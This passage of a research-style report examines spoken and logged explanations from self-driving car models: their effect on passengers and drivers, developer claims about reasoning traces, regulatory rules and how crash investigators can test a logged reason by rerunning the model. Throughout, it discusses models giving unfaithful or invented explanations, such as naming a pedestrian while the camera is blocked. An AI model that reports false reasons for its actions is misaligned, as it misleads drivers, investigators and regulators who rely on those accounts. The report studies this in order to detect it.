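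The type of fault also affects what a person inside the car can check. Dirt on a lens may block the camera while the windows stay clear, so a passenger could notice that "the road is clear" is false. Fog hides the road from both the camera and the passenger.

#### Passengers

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. Participants watched the road, used a phone on and off, or watched a video on it. One version of the car explained every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. The selective version seemed more appropriate and interrupted people much less, but trust did not differ between the two.

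Delaying an explanation is polite, but it makes a false one harder to catch. At 50 km/h a car travels about 280 metres in 20 seconds, so a pedestrian given as the reason for braking would be far behind by then. This study did not test that risk because its messages were prerecorded to fit the events.

Drivers can also miss an assistant's errors when it says less. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* tested a voice assistant that stated what the car was doing and gave more information only on request. The paper acknowledges that drivers who didn't ask heard less false information, and so had less chance to judge how reliable the assistant was.

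#### Drivers who must take over

In Level 3 automation, the car drives itself but can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used a typical request in its simulator. The car was traveling at 100 km/h, 7 seconds from a crash scene, when it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" without giving a reason.

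The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found that the average time drivers took to resume control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes the mean time covers 76 of the 194 metres before resuming control. A ten-word spoken reason lasts about 4 seconds at 150 words a minute. A driver who waited for it to finish before responding would have only 0.3 of the 7 seconds left, or 8 metres, and would need more time to check whether the reason was true.

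Overtrust matters most for these drivers. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier research that links higher trust in automation to slower takeovers and failure to act. In its own test, most drivers did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, although they had used the system for only a couple of hours on public roads. A hidden researcher was steering and handled the hazard, so not intervening did no harm. The study also didn't measure trust with a questionnaire.

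A vague explanation could keep trust high, and high trust could delay a takeover. Separate studies offer some support for each step, but none tested the whole sequence from a failed camera to a late takeover.

Unlike a passenger on a phone, a safety driver is already watching the road, but they still can't see whether the car's camera is blinded. An explanation such as "Slowing for traffic ahead" may suggest that the car has detected a stopped lorry when it has detected nothing. The car's actual braking is better evidence than the explanation.

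#### Remote operators

Omeiza and colleagues suggest that explanations that reveal perception errors could help remote operators decide when to take control, even if those explanations make passengers anxious. An operator may also have time to inspect the camera image and see the glare or dirt. But if the operator's only view comes from the blinded camera, they can detect the fault but can't see what the glare or dirt is hiding.

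The supporting evidence comes mainly from people inside the car. Omeiza and colleagues describe two studies by Kunze and colleagues. In one, an animated heartbeat that showed the system's uncertainty helped operators match their trust to the system's ability. In the other, a display in operators' peripheral vision reduced workload and improved takeovers, but these operators were watching the road and an instrument panel, whereas a remote operator has a different view and a different delay.

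### The case for explanations

Accurate explanations can help drivers even when they don't speed up a takeover. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes an experiment with 64 people in a Level 3 simulator. Compared with a basic display, an explanatory one did not significantly shorten takeover time, but it reduced variation in sideways speed by 46% and in steering angle by 58%. Drivers' ratings of trust and perceived safety were also more than 1.4 standard deviations higher.

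The steadier steering is the stronger result because it is a measured improvement in driving. The dataset's description suggests that the display may have helped drivers reach an appropriate level of trust. Higher trust alone doesn't show this, because trust is appropriate only if it falls when the system becomes unreliable.

Explanations can also improve understanding. In *Why Not Explain?*, a study of 101 people, explanations that gave a cause improved both understanding and performance at assessing the car's driving. Of the 30 people surveyed in *What's Happening* (2025), 21 said they felt uneasy when they couldn't understand a self-driving car's behaviour, and 27 expected explanations to increase their trust. The survey measured expectations, though, and Kaufman and colleagues found that comfort stayed below the middle of the scale even with correct explanations.

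The benefits of clear communication may not carry over to failures. In *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, Schneider (2025) found that clear communication improved passengers' experience in three experiments but had limits in a fourth, which examined failures that were not safety-critical.

### What to say when a camera is blocked

A car with a blocked front camera could stay silent, give a generic reason for slowing, or say that the camera is blocked. None of the studies here compares all three responses to a damaged camera, so the evidence comes from similar situations.

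| Wording | Closest test | Result | Why it may not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Hamid and colleagues, 41 passengers | Selective silence and delay reduced interruption without changing trust | Perception was working |
| "Slowing for traffic ahead" | Omeiza and colleagues, 39 passengers | Vague reasons caused no more anxiety than mostly correct specific ones | The errors were harmless |
| "Front camera blocked, slowing down" | Payre and colleagues, 38 drivers | An explicit fault led to more takeovers than a silent one | The fault was in the screens |

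The last test comes closest to comparing silence with an open warning. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, had drivers do another task while a simulated car drove itself. The silent failure removed the turn signals from the car's screens, while the explicit one displayed a ransomware attack. Drivers took over and stopped their other task more often after the explicit failure. That supports telling people about a fault, but a ransomware attack is much more alarming than a notice about dirt on a lens, so a camera warning could have a smaller effect.

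More takeovers are also not always better. Payre and colleagues found that drivers steered less well after taking over than the automation had before, so an unnecessary warning can make the car less safe for a while. A single explanation won't suit every fault either. *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, reports early results from a Level 3 simulator in which the benefit of explaining an attack on the car's systems seemed to depend on the type of attack. A University of Washington thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles During Safety-critical Events*, concludes from another simulator study that a fixed alert isn't enough to help people adjust their trust.

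Until someone runs the direct comparison, the listener's task is the best guide to wording. A driver needs the command first, with the reason afterwards or on a display. A passenger can hear both the fault and the response, as in "Front camera blocked, slowing down." This may cause more anxiety than a vague reason, but some anxiety is appropriate when the car's view is blocked. A remote operator needs the name of the camera, the time it failed and the last good image.

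The missing experiment would test all three wordings with the camera working and with it blocked, include some hazards the car fails to detect, and measure how often people intervene in each case. A good warning would increase interventions only when the camera is blocked, whereas one that merely frightens people would increase them in both conditions.

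## Language explanations as evidence for regulators and crash investigators

An explanation given to a passenger, such as "slowing for a pedestrian", can stay in a log for years. After a crash, an engineer, an insurer or a court may read it as an account of what the car detected and why it braked. Some developers present their models' explanations as suitable for this use.

### What developers have claimed

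In 2023, the British self-driving company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving. Wayve said in its press release that explaining decisions in natural language would help people trust AI decision-making. LINGO-1's successor, LINGO-2, plans a path and comments on its decisions. In the LINGO-2 announcement, carried by Automotive World, Wayve said that the model's close link between language and driving gives insight into how it understands a scene. The company described its early tests as "a strong initial signal" of what aligning explanations with decisions could achieve.

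NVIDIA makes stronger claims. Its post about Alpamayo 1 describes reasoning traces that "expose the logic behind each decision". A marketing page from June 2026, *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language*, promises better safety auditing from these traces. Another from the same month, *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers*, recommends visible logic traces to companies that have to meet regulatory requirements. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* calls this "as much a regulatory strategy as a technical one".

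The experiments on Alpamayo-1.5 don't support the claim that its traces show the logic of each decision, because the path it planned also depended on the images and the ego history.

#### Uses that don't need a faithful explanation

The best argument for written reasons is that they can be useful even if they didn't cause the action. Suppose a company has a million video clips, and in 500 of them the car slowed for a partly hidden pedestrian. A text search of the written reasons returns 2,000 clips, 400 of them correct, so reviewers watch 2,000 clips instead of a million. The search misses 100 of the 500, which hardly matters if the company only wants training examples, but makes its count 20% too low if it is counting incidents for a regulator.

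Searching clips by the model's explanations is less reliable when a camera is blocked. If the model writes "slowing for traffic ahead" whenever it can't see, the text for those clips will resemble the text for thousands of ordinary ones. Engineers should therefore search the camera-status records as well as the text.

NVIDIA says that comparing a model's reasoning trace with its planned path can also help engineers tell whether an error began in perception, reasoning or action. If the trace includes a stopped lorry but the path runs into it, it makes sense to check planning first. A trace that omits the lorry is less informative, because a model can encode an obstacle internally without including it in the trace.

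Alpamayo 2 Super can also draw boxes around the objects its text refers to, so a reviewer can check which pedestrian that is. On NVIDIA's internal test, the average overlap with the reference boxes was 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL 32B. The model can also summarize its plan as a short list of actions, which software can check against the path. The model scored 74.59 out of 100 on sideways actions and 61.91 on speeding up and slowing down, so the check is weaker for braking.

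None of these scores measures whether a model's stated reasons caused its driving. On NVIDIA's own reasoning benchmark, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. GPT-5.5 wasn't planning Alpamayo's path, so a model can evidently score well on this benchmark without producing the action it explains.

#### Who wrote the sentence, and when

An investigator also needs to know whether the explanation was generated before the crash. Alpamayo 2 Super can label recorded clips with reasons, and by default its input includes the path the car went on to take. Such labels can help with training, but the model might explain a stop convincingly because its input showed that the car stopped.

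The model that wrote the explanation may not be the one that drove. The Next Web reports that Alpamayo 2 Super is meant to train smaller models for use in cars, not to run in the car. If engineers use the large model to explain a smaller model's drive, the explanation is a second model's interpretation. The log should identify which model wrote each sentence and keep text generated during the drive separate from anything added later.

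### What the rules ask for

#### The UN safety case

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, who then incorporate it into their own law.

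Regulation 185 was still awaiting final adoption in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and the draft becomes final after six months unless more than one fifth of the parties object.

Both texts rely heavily on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer makes claims and supports them with reasoning and evidence, and authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

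Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car detects a blocked front camera within one second and slows down safely. A test that blocks the camera many times and counts late detections, misses and false alarms would be good evidence. A log in which the model outputs "camera blocked, slowing down" could illustrate the claim but not establish it, because the log leaves out the cases in which the camera was blocked and the model output "slowing for traffic" instead.

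The rules also call for explanations of some failures, which must come from the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes a clarification that the standards body SAE proposed in May 2026 for collisions during approval testing. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause, explain it and, if the driving system contributed, show how it had fixed the problem. A model's explanation such as "Slowing for a pedestrian" does not identify the root cause of a collision or show how a problem was fixed.

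Another proposal, from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group, would require the system to tell the driver promptly if it cancels a handover to them, and to give the reason, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fixed message triggered by the actual fault would be enough. A generated sentence would need an extra check that it named the correct fault.

#### What the recorder keeps

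The UN rules also require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists its contents as time-stamped events, such as the system switching on or off, and more detailed data around a collision, including vehicle motion and sensor information. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data through a publicly documented interface, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The summary of what the recorder must keep does not include the model's written reasons.

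An April 2026 correction to the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. At 50 km/h, the 7 seconds before a crash cover about 97 metres. If dirt hit the lens 20 seconds before the crash, the images would show that the camera was already blocked but not how that happened.

The recorded images may also be poorer than those the model received. A June 2026 conference listing, Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation*, describes the necessary resolution as still under debate. A pedestrian might be visible in the model's input but unrecognizable in the recording, so a poor recording can't prove that the model described someone who wasn't there.

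In an October 2026 paper, Japan raised concerns that when a system is trained to do the whole driving task, it is hard to see how it makes decisions, reproduce its behaviour and find the root causes of accidents. Another paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for independent evidence when software has learned to recognize unfamiliar conditions. By the same reasoning, a model's statement that it can see well shouldn't be the only evidence that its camera works.

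#### National and EU rules

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would make it an offence for a regulated company, or one seeking that status, to give the government false or misleading safety information. The official text still lists this section as prospective, meaning not yet in force. If it takes effect, a company that submitted an unchecked explanation for braking, such as "slowing for a pedestrian", could create a legal problem for itself instead of meeting a duty to explain.

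The Act also provides for data collection and for inspectors who investigate incidents. According to a briefing by PACTS (2024), a British transport safety council, companies responsible for self-driving cars must collect and share data for safety and regulatory compliance. The law firm Ashfords' summary, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, lists powers to search premises, seize vehicles and request documents. These powers could matter more than any logged explanation, because an investigator may need the manufacturer's model to reproduce the decision.

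An EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires documentation showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and a single generated explanation can't show that. Most of the 2024 AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so duties on record-keeping and transparency would reach carmakers through those rules.

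A separate EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, covers the ordinary event data recorder, which stores details of a crash. It doesn't require data from a sensor that wasn't working, or the date, time or location. An investigator therefore can't match this record to a sentence in the model's log by clock time alone, and may have to line up the changes in speed.

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The reports describe the crash and its circumstances, and a model's explanation cannot replace those facts. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case and data capture among the planned topics, with comments open until July 31, 2027. In the Tesla visibility investigation, NHTSA has asked for measured detection rates and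 thresholds.

China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That statement doesn't show whether a manufacturer must record or explain a model's reasons.

### A blocked camera and a pedestrian in the log

Suppose a lorry throws mud over the front camera of a car running a model like Alpamayo. Seconds later the car is slowing, with "slowing for a pedestrian" recorded in its log, and a van hits it from behind. Slowing may have been right if someone was stepping into the road, but if nobody was there, the logged explanation could lead investigators to wrongly excuse the manufacturer.

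SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that the driving system may be the only witness to a collision. Investigators still need to check the language model's explanation against records that the model didn't generate.

| Record | What it can show | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames from every camera | Whether a pedestrian was visible in any image | The model may have received a cropped or resized version |
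| Camera status, with times | When the software detected the mud, and which other software it informed | "Working" may mean only that the detector missed the fault |
| Lidar and radar data, if fitted | Whether another sensor detected someone | The language model may not have received these data |
| Planned paths and brake commands | Whether the model or separate safety software started the slowing | The clocks may disagree |
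| Exact prompt, ego history, model version and random seed | Whether the same inputs produce the same sentence and path again | A software update may have replaced the model |

An investigator would check the camera frames first. The side cameras might show a pedestrian at the kerb, and the model might have used that view. It is less likely to have used an earlier, clear view from the front camera, because NVIDIA's simulator setup for Alpamayo 2 Super supplies only four recent frames per camera. At ten frames a second these span 0.3 seconds, so all the front frames would be muddy four seconds after the mud landed.

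The camera status could explain why the car slowed even if there was no pedestrian. If the car's safety software detected the mud and reduced speed, slowing was reasonable but the stated reason was wrong. If the software detected nothing, something else caused the braking, and investigators have to examine that as a second fault.

#### Running the decision again

The investigator should first rerun the model with every input unchanged. NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super uses random sampling and fixes the seed, the number from which the random choices start. Without the original seed, the model might write a different sentence from the same images. If this rerun doesn't reproduce the logged sentence and path, later reruns may be testing a different model or different inputs.

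Repeating the run with 100 other seeds also helps. If the model mentions a pedestrian in 95 of them, the logged sentence was typical for those inputs. If only three mention one, the sentence was a rare result, and the investigator should check whether the path varies as much as the text.

The next reruns change one input at a time. In this invented example, the car had slowed to 45 km/h when the model wrote the sentence.

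| Rerun | Reason written or supplied | Planned distance in six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as logged | "Slowing for a pedestrian" | 50 m |
| All images black | "Slowing for a pedestrian" | 52 m |
| Reason paraphrased | "Reducing speed for someone on foot" | 51 m |
| Reason edited | "The road is clear" | 54 m |
| Ego history changed to a steady 45 km/h | "Keeping speed" | 74 m |

The model generated a sentence about a pedestrian even when its input images were black, so the sentence didn't depend on camera evidence of one. A real pedestrian could have been on the road by coincidence, so the original frames and the data from the other sensors still matter.

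Editing the reason added 4 metres to the plan, compared with 1 metre for the paraphrase and 24 metres for changing the ego history. In this example, the model planned to slow down mainly because the car was already slowing. The investigator then has to find out what started the slowing, which might be the safety software or an earlier plan.

Different results would point elsewhere:

- **The black-image run plans 74 metres and mentions no pedestrian.** The images probably mattered. Blanking one camera at a time can identify which, and erasing any pedestrian visible in that camera tests whether the car slowed for that person.
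- **"The road is clear" raises the plan to 74 metres, but the paraphrase doesn't.** The words had a large effect on the braking. If the frames and the other sensors show nobody, the car braked because of a pedestrian that the model invented.
- **Every run plans about 50 metres.** None of the inputs changed so far explains the slowing. The navigation instruction is one remaining candidate, and so is a speed limit imposed by other software.

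The investigator should also repeat the black-image test with grey images and with similar mud on every camera. These reruns show how the model behaves with those inputs, but only the logs from the drive can show whether its plan reached the brakes.

### A lead, a record or a proof

Using a model's explanation as a lead requires the least evidence. The investigator needs to know that the log is authentic, which model wrote the explanation and when. An explanation such as "Slowing for a pedestrian" is then a good reason to check the side cameras and ask witnesses about anyone on foot. Even if the explanation proves false, it may show that the model invents pedestrians when its camera is blocked. Investigators shouldn't drop a line of inquiry because the log contains no such explanation.

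An investigator can treat the sentence as a record of what the car perceived only if error rates have been measured under the same conditions. Suppose an investigator puts the chance that a pedestrian was present at 10% before reading the log. The table uses invented rates to show how much the sentence should change that estimate.

| Front camera | Model writes "pedestrian" when one is there | When none is there | Chance of a pedestrian, given the sentence |
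|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2% | 83% |
| Blocked | 35% | 30% | 11% |

A model's sentence reporting a pedestrian is strong evidence when the camera is clear but adds almost nothing when it is blocked, because the model then writes the sentence nearly as often when nobody is there. A manufacturer that wants investigators to rely on such sentences should publish how often the model writes them with and without a pedestrian present, for each type of camera fault and for places such as crossings, where a guess is more likely to be right. In an individual case, the investigator still needs an image or another sensor reading that shows the pedestrian.

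Even if the pedestrian mentioned in a model's explanation was really there, that doesn't prove why the car braked. Rerunning the model on the same input has to produce the same decision. Editing the stated reason has to change the path in the way the new words imply, while paraphrasing it has to leave the path nearly the same. The investigator also has to rule out separate braking software as the cause. If the claim is that the car reacted to a person it saw, the investigator has to show that it doesn't brake when the person is removed from the images. Published tests of driving models don't show that explanations reliably meet this standard.

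How much proof an investigation needs depends on its purpose. According to the official *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the UK Act, inspectors under the Act investigate and make recommendations to improve safety, not to assign blame. They could reasonably recommend testing for invented pedestrians after finding a single sentence in a model's explanation that mentions a pedestrian without supporting evidence. A court deciding whether the braking was justified would need much more evidence about whether the pedestrian was there and what caused the car to brake.

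Some legal questions don't depend on the model's explanation. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organization TRL, notes that the recorder can confirm whether the automated system was in control. If it was, the company responsible for the system can be liable in Great Britain instead of the person in the car. Investigators can establish who was in control from the time-stamped activation record, whether or not there was a pedestrian.
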